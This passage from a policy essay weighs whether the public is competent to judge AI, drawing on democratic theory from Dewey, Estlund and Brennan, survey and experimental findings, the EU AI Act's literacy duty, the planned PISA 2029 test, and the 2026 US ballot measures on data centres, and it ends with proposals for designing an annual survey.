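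The formula holds for any set of guesses, so it can't show that the public is more accurate than the experts. Experts whose guesses were similar would still be more accurate if each guess was close enough to the truth. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the public's individual forecasts were much worse than the experts'.

Landemore's case is stronger for problems where people can recognise a good idea once somebody suggests it. A nurse, a teacher and a deaf customer would probably think of possible harms to a chatbot's users that a group of engineers would miss, and the engineers would recognise them immediately once told.

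### Citizens choose the aims, experts the means

The philosopher John Dewey answered Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). Dewey agreed that most people lack expert knowledge but did not think this entitled experts to rule. He wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He thought experts who stopped listening to the public would lose touch with the needs they were meant to serve, so his remedy for ignorance was better public discussion.

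People feel many of AI's effects directly. A job applicant whom an algorithm rejected without explanation knows of a problem that the algorithm's designers may not. Dewey's argument is less helpful for dangers that nobody has felt yet, and extinction is the extreme case.

Thomas Christiano turns Dewey's idea into a division of labour. Citizens choose society's aims and decide how to trade them off, and the rest of the state works out how to achieve them. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, places this among the few proposals that try to respect political equality while recognising that some people know more than others. For instance, voters could decide, without knowing how a language model works, to accept a year's delay in new medicines in return for a given reduction in the risk of catastrophe, and leave experts to find the rules that achieve it.

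Christiano now considers the model incomplete. Citizens do not really control a society if they have no idea whether it is pursuing the aims they chose. They need some factual knowledge to be reasonably confident that it is, and affluent and educated people have more of that knowledge. Politicians also tend to listen more to these people. As a remedy, Christiano proposes giving workers more say in their firms, directly or through unions, which could make them better informed and more powerful in politics.

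AI creates a further difficulty because the best trade-off depends on disputed facts. Two voters may weigh lives against medicines in the same way, but if one puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 50%, they will want very different rules. Voters who leave these estimates to experts must still decide which experts to believe.

Anne Jeffrey defends a more limited role for experts, in which specialised institutions could issue binding directives in their own fields, but each directive would have to leave citizens several options they could act on. For example, an AI agency might require hospitals to check chatbots' medical advice but let them choose among three approved methods. Whoever lists the options still has considerable power, but less than someone who picks a single option for everybody.

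### "What makes you boss?"

By David Estlund's argument, it is a fallacy to conclude that people have a right to govern AI just because they know best how to do it. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), a reply to Caplan, Estlund compares the claim that economists should have more votes because they know more with the claim that Catholics should rule if their religion is true. People who doubt the religion have no reason to accept its authority, even if it is true.

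In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) argues that the further reason must be acceptable to every qualified point of view, meaning all views except those that are crazy, vicious or otherwise disqualified. Results still matter in this theory. If only fairness counted, a government could choose policies by flipping a coin and save the cost of elections. For Estlund, democracy has authority because it tends to do better than random choice and is the best method that all qualified points of view can accept. Low ability would therefore be a serious problem for his theory if it made public decisions about AI worse than random, as the systematic errors Caplan describes could.

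Estlund also thinks reasonable people could worry about hidden biases among the knowledgeable. Caplan controlled for income, gender and race, but they may have other biases that nobody has thought to measure. Many AI experts work for AI companies, which is a likely source of such bias.

Brennan replies that the competence principle gives nobody a right to rule and only denies power to the incompetent. This distinction matters less in practice than it seems to, because if an exam took the vote from 60% of adults, the other 40% would choose the government for everyone.

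Brennan accepts, for the sake of argument, that a voter exam would be unjust because reasonable people would disagree about where to draw the line. But people can also dispute where to set the voting age, and Brennan thinks a fair exam would be about as unjust as that age limit, while universal suffrage is as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries. However, everyone starts below the voting age and nearly everyone reaches it, whereas an exam could exclude the same people for life. Brennan points out that they could study and try again, but studying is much harder for someone with two jobs than for a student.

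*Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* starts from Brennan's account of legitimacy but rejects his remedy of restricting the vote, which cannot guarantee a competent decision. It places more of the responsibility for competent decisions on political parties. If every party offered a sound programme, voters could easily choose competently among them.

Others think that citizens have a claim to equal power even if someone else would govern better. The entry on democracy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two arguments for this. One is that a people's right to govern itself, like an individual's, includes a right to make some mistakes. The other is that when people disagree about how to organise the society they share, only an equal say publicly treats them as equals. On either view, low scores are a reason to help citizens judge better, not to replace them.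 Instrumentalists hold that only good results can justify power over other people, so evidence about ability matters a great deal to them, though it can't show which side is right.

### What would people want if they knew more?

Ignorance does little political harm if well-informed people want the same policies as everyone else. To find out whether they do, political scientists estimate "enlightened preferences", the opinions the public would hold if it knew more. Scott Althaus did this for the United States in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), using surveys that included both a knowledge quiz and questions about policy. In simplified form, the method fits an equation such as

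support = a + b × knowledge + c × group + d × (knowledge × group)

where "group" stands for characteristics such as education, income or race, and the last term allows knowledge to affect groups differently. The researcher then gives everyone the top knowledge score, leaves their other characteristics unchanged and calculates the average support.

Here is an invented example about strict licensing for AI developers.

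| Group | Share of the public | Support licensing |
|---|---|---|
| No degree, badly informed | 45% | 70% |
| No degree, well informed | 5% | 65% |
| Degree, badly informed | 30% | 50% |
| Degree, well informed | 20% | 45% |

About 59% of the public supports licensing. If everyone were well informed, support would be 45% among the half of the public with degrees and 65% among the half without, or 55% overall. If only people who are already well informed could vote, support would be 49%, because four-fifths of them have degrees. Requiring voters to pass a knowledge exam would therefore defeat a policy that most people support and would still support if they knew more.

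Althaus found that the enlightened public's preferences differed systematically from the real public's, which supports Caplan's claim that errors do not cancel out. But the estimates assume that knowledge causes the difference. People who follow politics closely may also be more curious, more partisan or more confident in ways the survey did not record, and teaching other people facts would not give them those traits.

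Martin Gilens avoided this problem in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001) by telling randomly chosen people a specific fact. Foreign aid was a good subject because many Americans greatly overestimate how much the government spends on it. In a survey that Caplan cites, 41% thought it was one of the two largest areas of the federal budget. Gilens told some people that foreign aid took less than one cent of every dollar the government spent, and they were less likely to want it cut than people who weren't told.

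Estimating what an informed public would think still requires someone to decide which facts count. A quiz on how language models work and a quiz on what AI researchers fear could lead to different estimates of informed opinion on licensing. Mini-publics teach people about the issue instead of using a statistical model, but their organisers must also choose which facts to include. Even a perfect estimate would count everyone's informed opinion equally, so it would support informing people rather than taking away their votes.

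### Literacy tests

The United States has made political rights depend on test results before. From the late nineteenth century until the 1960s, Southern states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. In Mississippi, the local registrar could choose a section of the state constitution, ask an applicant to interpret it and decide whether the answer was good enough. Officials could give Black applicants harder passages and mark their answers more strictly. In *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), the Supreme Court noted that a white applicant in Louisiana had passed by writing "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH".

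The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests in much of the South. Within about two years, the share of Black adults in Mississippi registered to vote rose from about 7% to about 60%. Christiano cites research by the economic historian Gavin Wright showing that Black Southerners had lost state resources, including education funding, when they lost the vote, and regained much of this fairly soon after the act. Many poor whites, whom literacy tests and poll taxes had also kept from voting, benefited too. People who had supposedly been unfit to vote proved quite capable of using their votes to improve their lives.

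Even with honest examiners, graduates would pass an AI exam more often than other people, and individual results would be unreliable. In the AICOS results, people with degrees scored about half a standard deviation higher than people without them. If scores follow a bell curve, a pass mark halfway between the two averages would pass about 60% of graduates and 40% of everyone else. On the 12-item version with a pass mark of 8, someone whose true score was 9 would fail about one time in six by chance.

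The examiners might not be honest, either. Brennan admits that parties could use an exam to disenfranchise their opponents and that interest groups would fight to control the agency in charge. An AI company would have a strong interest in whether "AI is safe when humans supervise it" was marked true or false. Brennan suggests trying an exam first in one small, relatively uncorrupt American state, such as New Hampshire. A trial could show whether the restricted electorate voted differently, but people would have to agree on what a better result was before they could tell whether it voted better.

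### Would officials, companies or AI systems do better?

Researchers have tested the public's ability to judge AI claims far more than the ability of those who might decide instead. Elected officials do have better reasons to learn than voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a widely accepted estimate that a voter has a one in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. A single legislator quite often affects whether a law passes, and can lose office over it. But the threat of losing office improves decisions only if voters can recognise bad ones.

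The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that nearly any voter could recognize a disaster and help vote out the government responsible. That may be enough to deal with a faulty benefits algorithm, but it would not be enough for an AI catastrophe that nobody could reverse.

Companies know more about their own models than anyone else, but their interests differ from the public's. Suppose that the public picks the better of two policies 60% of the time, and that a company can tell 80% of the time which policy serves a given goal. When the company wants what is good for the public, it chooses the better policy 80% of the time. When their interests conflict, it does so only 20% of the time, by mistake. If they conflict in a third of decisions, the company makes the better choice for the public

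⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 20% = 60%

of the time, exactly as often as the public itself. With more frequent conflicts, the less competent public does better. Greater skill makes a decision-maker more dangerous when its aims are wrong.

Brennan's principle could also count against the companies. Strictly, it covers only decisions imposed by force, and companies do not impose theirs that way. But the reason behind it, that nobody should expose others to undue risk through careless decisions, also applies to a developer whose product could endanger people who never agreed to use it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that developers do not understand the systems they build, the developers would also fail the competence test.

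A current chatbot could probably pass most AI literacy tests, so if high scores gave anyone a right to rule, it would have a stronger right than almost any citizen. Few people who want to give graduates extra votes would accept that conclusion. Estlund's question about what makes the expert the boss applies to a machine at least as well as to an economist. An AI system that advised on AI regulation would also be making claims about systems like itself, and people would have to judge whether those claims were true before letting it decide.

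## How do governments use these measurements, and how should they?

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 required organisations that develop AI systems, or use them at work, to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. In July 2026 an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), replaced that article. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the amending law's preamble, strict duties did not suit every organisation and burdened small companies in particular.

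The European Commission had proposed dropping the duty and having governments merely encourage literacy instead, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that the Parliament voted 569 to 45 for amendments that kept the duty in the weaker form.

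There is a good case for not requiring each employee to reach a set level of knowledge, because a short test cannot reliably identify who knows enough. But an employer can now comply with Article 4 by running a course that teaches nothing. Group averages would be precise enough to reveal this. With the 12-question test described earlier, testing 200 employees before a course and another 200 after it would be enough to detect an average gain of about half a question. Article 4 does not require such a check, and it covers staff, not customers or voters.

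### The PISA test in 2029

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, plans to add a direct test of media and AI literacy in 2029 to PISA, its international survey of 15-year-olds. ACER, the Australian organisation that will run the survey, says it will cover more than 90 countries and economies. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan in a first draft that the OECD will revise.

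Some of the proposed tasks come close to judging claims. In one, the student plays a journalist whose manager has sent them a trending news story. The student searches a simulated internet, decides whether the story is accurate, partially accurate or inaccurate, and sends back sources supporting that answer. In a shorter task, students decide whether images are AI-generated and explain why. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues also want long tasks because students' answers to short, abstract questions may not match how they would really behave.

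However, the draft recommends spending only a quarter of the testing time on analysing and evaluating. Another quarter goes to creating media, and the rest to three other skills, with tasks such as sorting files into folders. A country's overall score could therefore rise even if its students had become no better at judging claims. To find out how well students judge claims, governments would need separate results for the evaluation tasks, split into accurate and inaccurate material.

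Schools may need this information sooner. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of students in OECD countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, and that reading skills such as evaluating information have declined. Results from the 2029 test will probably not appear before 2030, and most of the students who take it won't be old enough to vote until about 2032.

### National surveys

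Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has a duty to research media literacy and regularly surveys adults. Its *Adults' media use and attitudes report 2026* (2026) draws largely on tracking surveys. ISPreview, a British broadband news site, has published results from scored tasks, in which 88% of people aged 16 to 24 recognised a fake social media profile. People aged 55 to 74 were the most accurate at identifying paid-for search results, but only 59% of them did so.

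The UK government's *A safe, informed digital nation*, a plan for improving media literacy, notes that people who feel confident about spotting misinformation can still struggle to recognise fake profiles. Testing whether people can recognise them is a better basis for policy than asking about confidence alone. But somebody who calls every profile fake would pass a test that uses only fake profiles, so the results should also show how often people correctly identify genuine ones.

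The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) tracks public attitudes to AI through a repeated survey, and its *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) gives results from the fourth wave. *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* (Trendall, 2024) reports that more than 5,000 people took part and that concerns dominated their views.

A government can easily lose a trend when it changes its surveys. Another DSIT survey, the new Public Engagement Survey, ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and took over topics such as digital skills from an older survey. DSIT warns readers not to compare the two sets of results directly, because the methods and questions changed. It did publish the full questionnaire, so others can repeat the new questions exactly.

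When a law is contested, politicians often get their polls from interest groups. This happened with California's SB 1047, where supporters and opponents each produced polls that favoured their side.

### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. They sided against the industry in all but one, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city charter. Those in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed the project. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

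These votes involved no test of ability, and a test of AI knowledge would have been mostly irrelevant. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among voters' concerns. Residents can decide whether they want a large industrial building nearby without knowing how a language model works, but they do need to judge whether claims about how much the building would add to their electricity bills are true.

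The 40 wins probably overstate opposition nationwide. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and people are most likely to start one where opposition is already strong. But opposition extended beyond those towns. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

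In the same exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Five months earlier, in June, 6% of voters in The Argument's poll had put AI among their two most important issues. The campaign may have changed some minds, but the questions were also very different. The exit poll question also covered data centres, and a voter can call an issue a major factor without ranking it above any other. A candidate would have underrated the issue from the June figure alone and might overrate it from the November figure alone.

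Politicians had begun to respond before the vote. In September, Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium. The state's senator-elect, James Talarico, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

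### What people want from AI rules

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) examined what people want from rules on AI itself, which the data centre votes do not show. The study asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal promoted either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random so they could measure how each one affected people's choices.

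The aim mattered most. People chose a safety proposal 12 percentage points more often than an innovation proposal, while the gaps for the other two features were about three points. The 12 points understate the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. If q is the share of choices that went to the safety proposal when the aims differed, then

0.57 × (q − (1 − q)) = 0.12

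and q is about 0.61. So people leaned clearly towards safety, but about four choices in ten went the other way.

Preferences differed by country. In China, the preference for safety was not statistically significant, and people preferred national rules. Brazilians slightly preferred rules made by companies. Americans preferred safety and government authority but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which emphasises innovation and leaves much to the market, fits public preferences worst, even among Americans.

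People read a balanced account of benefits and risks before choosing, and the questionnaire is public. But the experiment presented "people's safety against AI harms" without any trade-off, such as slower medical progress, so it shows which aim people prefer in the abstract, not how much they would give up for it.

### How officials and parties respond

Local officials in the United States have also become more supportive of regulating AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, put the same questions to about 500 elected officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Support for regulation rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The overall change is about three times its margin of error, and wording cannot explain it because the questions stayed the same. Officials may have been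 following their voters, or both may have reacted to ChatGPT.

Across the two surveys, 52% of the officials felt too poorly informed to make AI-related decisions, and 57% thought they were unlikely to face any in the next few years. By 2026, however, many towns were fighting over data centres. The officials' self-ratings are weak evidence of how well they would judge, but they are a reason not to assume that officials know more than the public.

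In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) looked for reasons political parties had not campaigned more on AI. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI, automation and the economy from an invented politician. Everyone then said whether they would sign one of three petitions and whether politicians should intervene.

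| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | no significant change |

The balanced statement made people more likely to want action from politicians but less willing to take action themselves. A survey that asked only about opinions would have missed the second effect. Willingness also predicted behaviour poorly, since only about 3% of the whole sample signed a petition. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on policy preferences.

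Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties hesitate to make AI an issue. However, the pessimistic statement did not discourage people from signing, and all three statements were about the economy in general. The data centre campaigns were about a specific building and electricity bill, and a vote would settle the matter. Politicians who concluded from the 2024 data that AI cannot mobilise voters would have been proved wrong in 2026.

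### Matching findings to decisions

People often cannot tell that an image or video is AI-generated, so governments should rely more on proof of origin than on public vigilance. The AI Act already moves in this direction, since Article 50(2) requires companies to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems new to the market, and since 2 December to older ones (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026).

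Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 images are AI-generated, and that 80 of the 100 carry a mark. Software that checks for the mark would flag those 80 and no real photographs. People as good as the volunteers in Tan and colleagues' experiment would flag about 65 of the generated images and 322 real ones. But the 20 unmarked images would probably include most of those made to deceive, because a forger can remove the mark or use a tool that never adds one. So news organisations and public bodies also need a way to prove that their own pictures are real, such as cameras that add a digital signature.

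Governments should address errors in a chatbot's answers with requirements on the product rather than warnings to users. Suppose a chatbot gives five wrong answers in 100 and users accept four of the five, the same 80% rate as Shaw and Nave's participants. If training doubled the share of errors users caught, they would accept three. If the company instead halved the number of errors and users were as careful as before, they would accept two. Users might check less as the chatbot improved, so a regulator should require tests that measure what real users finally decide.

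The EU has postponed many of its product duties. Rules for high-risk AI systems, in areas such as employment, education and essential services, were due in August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas, they will now apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers delayed them because the technical standards that companies need were late. If people are poor at catching errors, this delay probably matters more to the public than the softer wording of Article 4. Even when the rules apply, they will not cover most everyday questions to a chatbot.

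Legislators should not decide a bill on a single poll if opinion changes with the wording of the question. A legislative committee could ask supporters and opponents to write one question each, then have a neutral pollster put each question to a random half of the same sample. Support under the opponents' wording is much better evidence of public backing than a large majority under the supporters' wording. If the two questions give opposite results, many people do not yet have a firm view of the bill.

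Since opposing arguments and accurate information can improve people's judgement, governments should pay for them. Since 2010, for example, panels of about 20 Oregon voters have studied some statewide ballot measures for several days and written a page of findings on each for the official voters' pamphlet. A town voting on a data centre could convene a similar panel and have an independent engineer check the claims about electricity and water. Councillors need help too, and Hatz and colleagues recommend training and support for officials.

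### Ways to misuse the results

Once governments publish scores, schools have a reason to teach whatever raises them. The Commission and the OECD have already produced a school framework with 19 AI competences, which Digital Watch's *EU and OECD launch AI literacy framework for schools* links to the PISA test. Some teaching to the test could be useful, because a student who practises checking sources for a test also learns to check sources. But a school could also drill students to look for malformed hands in old AI images, or to distrust everything. Test makers can avoid rewarding blanket distrust by scoring students' answers on accurate and inaccurate stories separately.

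Low scores also give politicians and companies an excuse to ignore the public. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, only 24% correctly answered that language models work by prediction, less than the roughly 33% expected from random guessing among the three options. A lobbyist could present this as proof that the public wants regulation out of ignorance. Yet Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who answered their questions about AI correctly supported regulation more than those who did not. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the lobbyist were right, though the correlation does not show that learning about AI makes people want more rules.

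The opposite mistake is to treat an unstable majority as a mandate. The pessimistic statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment raised support for intervention by almost seven points, but the effect did not last. A government that passed a law because of such a rise might lose majority support before the law took effect. Votes have more authority than polls, but only on the question that voters answered. The people of Edgewater voted against having data centres there, but they did not vote on whether companies should slow the development of advanced AI, so campaigners for a slowdown should not count them as supporters.

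When opinion is unsettled, governments can choose measures that are easy to reverse. Hinojosa's proposed moratorium would end when Texas passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, whereas a ban in a city charter is harder to undo. The same reasoning can favour acting early, because finished data centres and some harms from AI are also hard to undo.

### What a regular survey should contain

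A government could get much better information from one well-designed survey a year. It might include 4,000 adults, chosen at random from postal addresses, with a paper version for people who are not online.

Part of the survey should repeat the same opinion questions every year. With 4,000 respondents, a change of about two percentage points, or about three after allowing for weighting, would be unlikely to be due to chance. Some questions should make people choose between AI and other priorities, or between safety and something else they value. When the wording has to change, half of the respondents should get the old version and half the new one for a year. Comparing the two halves would show how much of any change came from the wording, so later results could still be compared with earlier ones.

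Performance tasks would take up more of the interview. Each person could judge a dozen answers, half of them wrong, from widely used chatbots, and could look things up as they would at home. Different people should see different answers, so that the results do not depend on a few unusual ones. The survey should report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, along with how sure they were each time. Repeating some items from year to year would make the scores comparable, and adding new ones would cover the mistakes current models make.

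Respondents should also read a short argument about AI. Half should get an intact version and half a control version with a damaged step. As in the study proposed earlier, some arguments should claim that AI is dangerous and others that it is safe. On the same assumptions, a survey with two groups of 2,000 could detect a difference of about 1.3 points between the two versions. Repeating it every year would show whether the public was becoming more responsive to good reasons or just more worried.

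A sample of legislators and local officials should do the same tasks as the public. Otherwise, people will keep comparing the public's measured ability with officials' ability, which nobody has measured.

The government should publish the exact wording and order of the opinion questions, along with both versions of every argument. It should keep the performance tasks secret while they are in use, because schools and training companies could coach people on them. Once it stops using a task, it should publish the task with its answer key so that outsiders can check whether the key is right.
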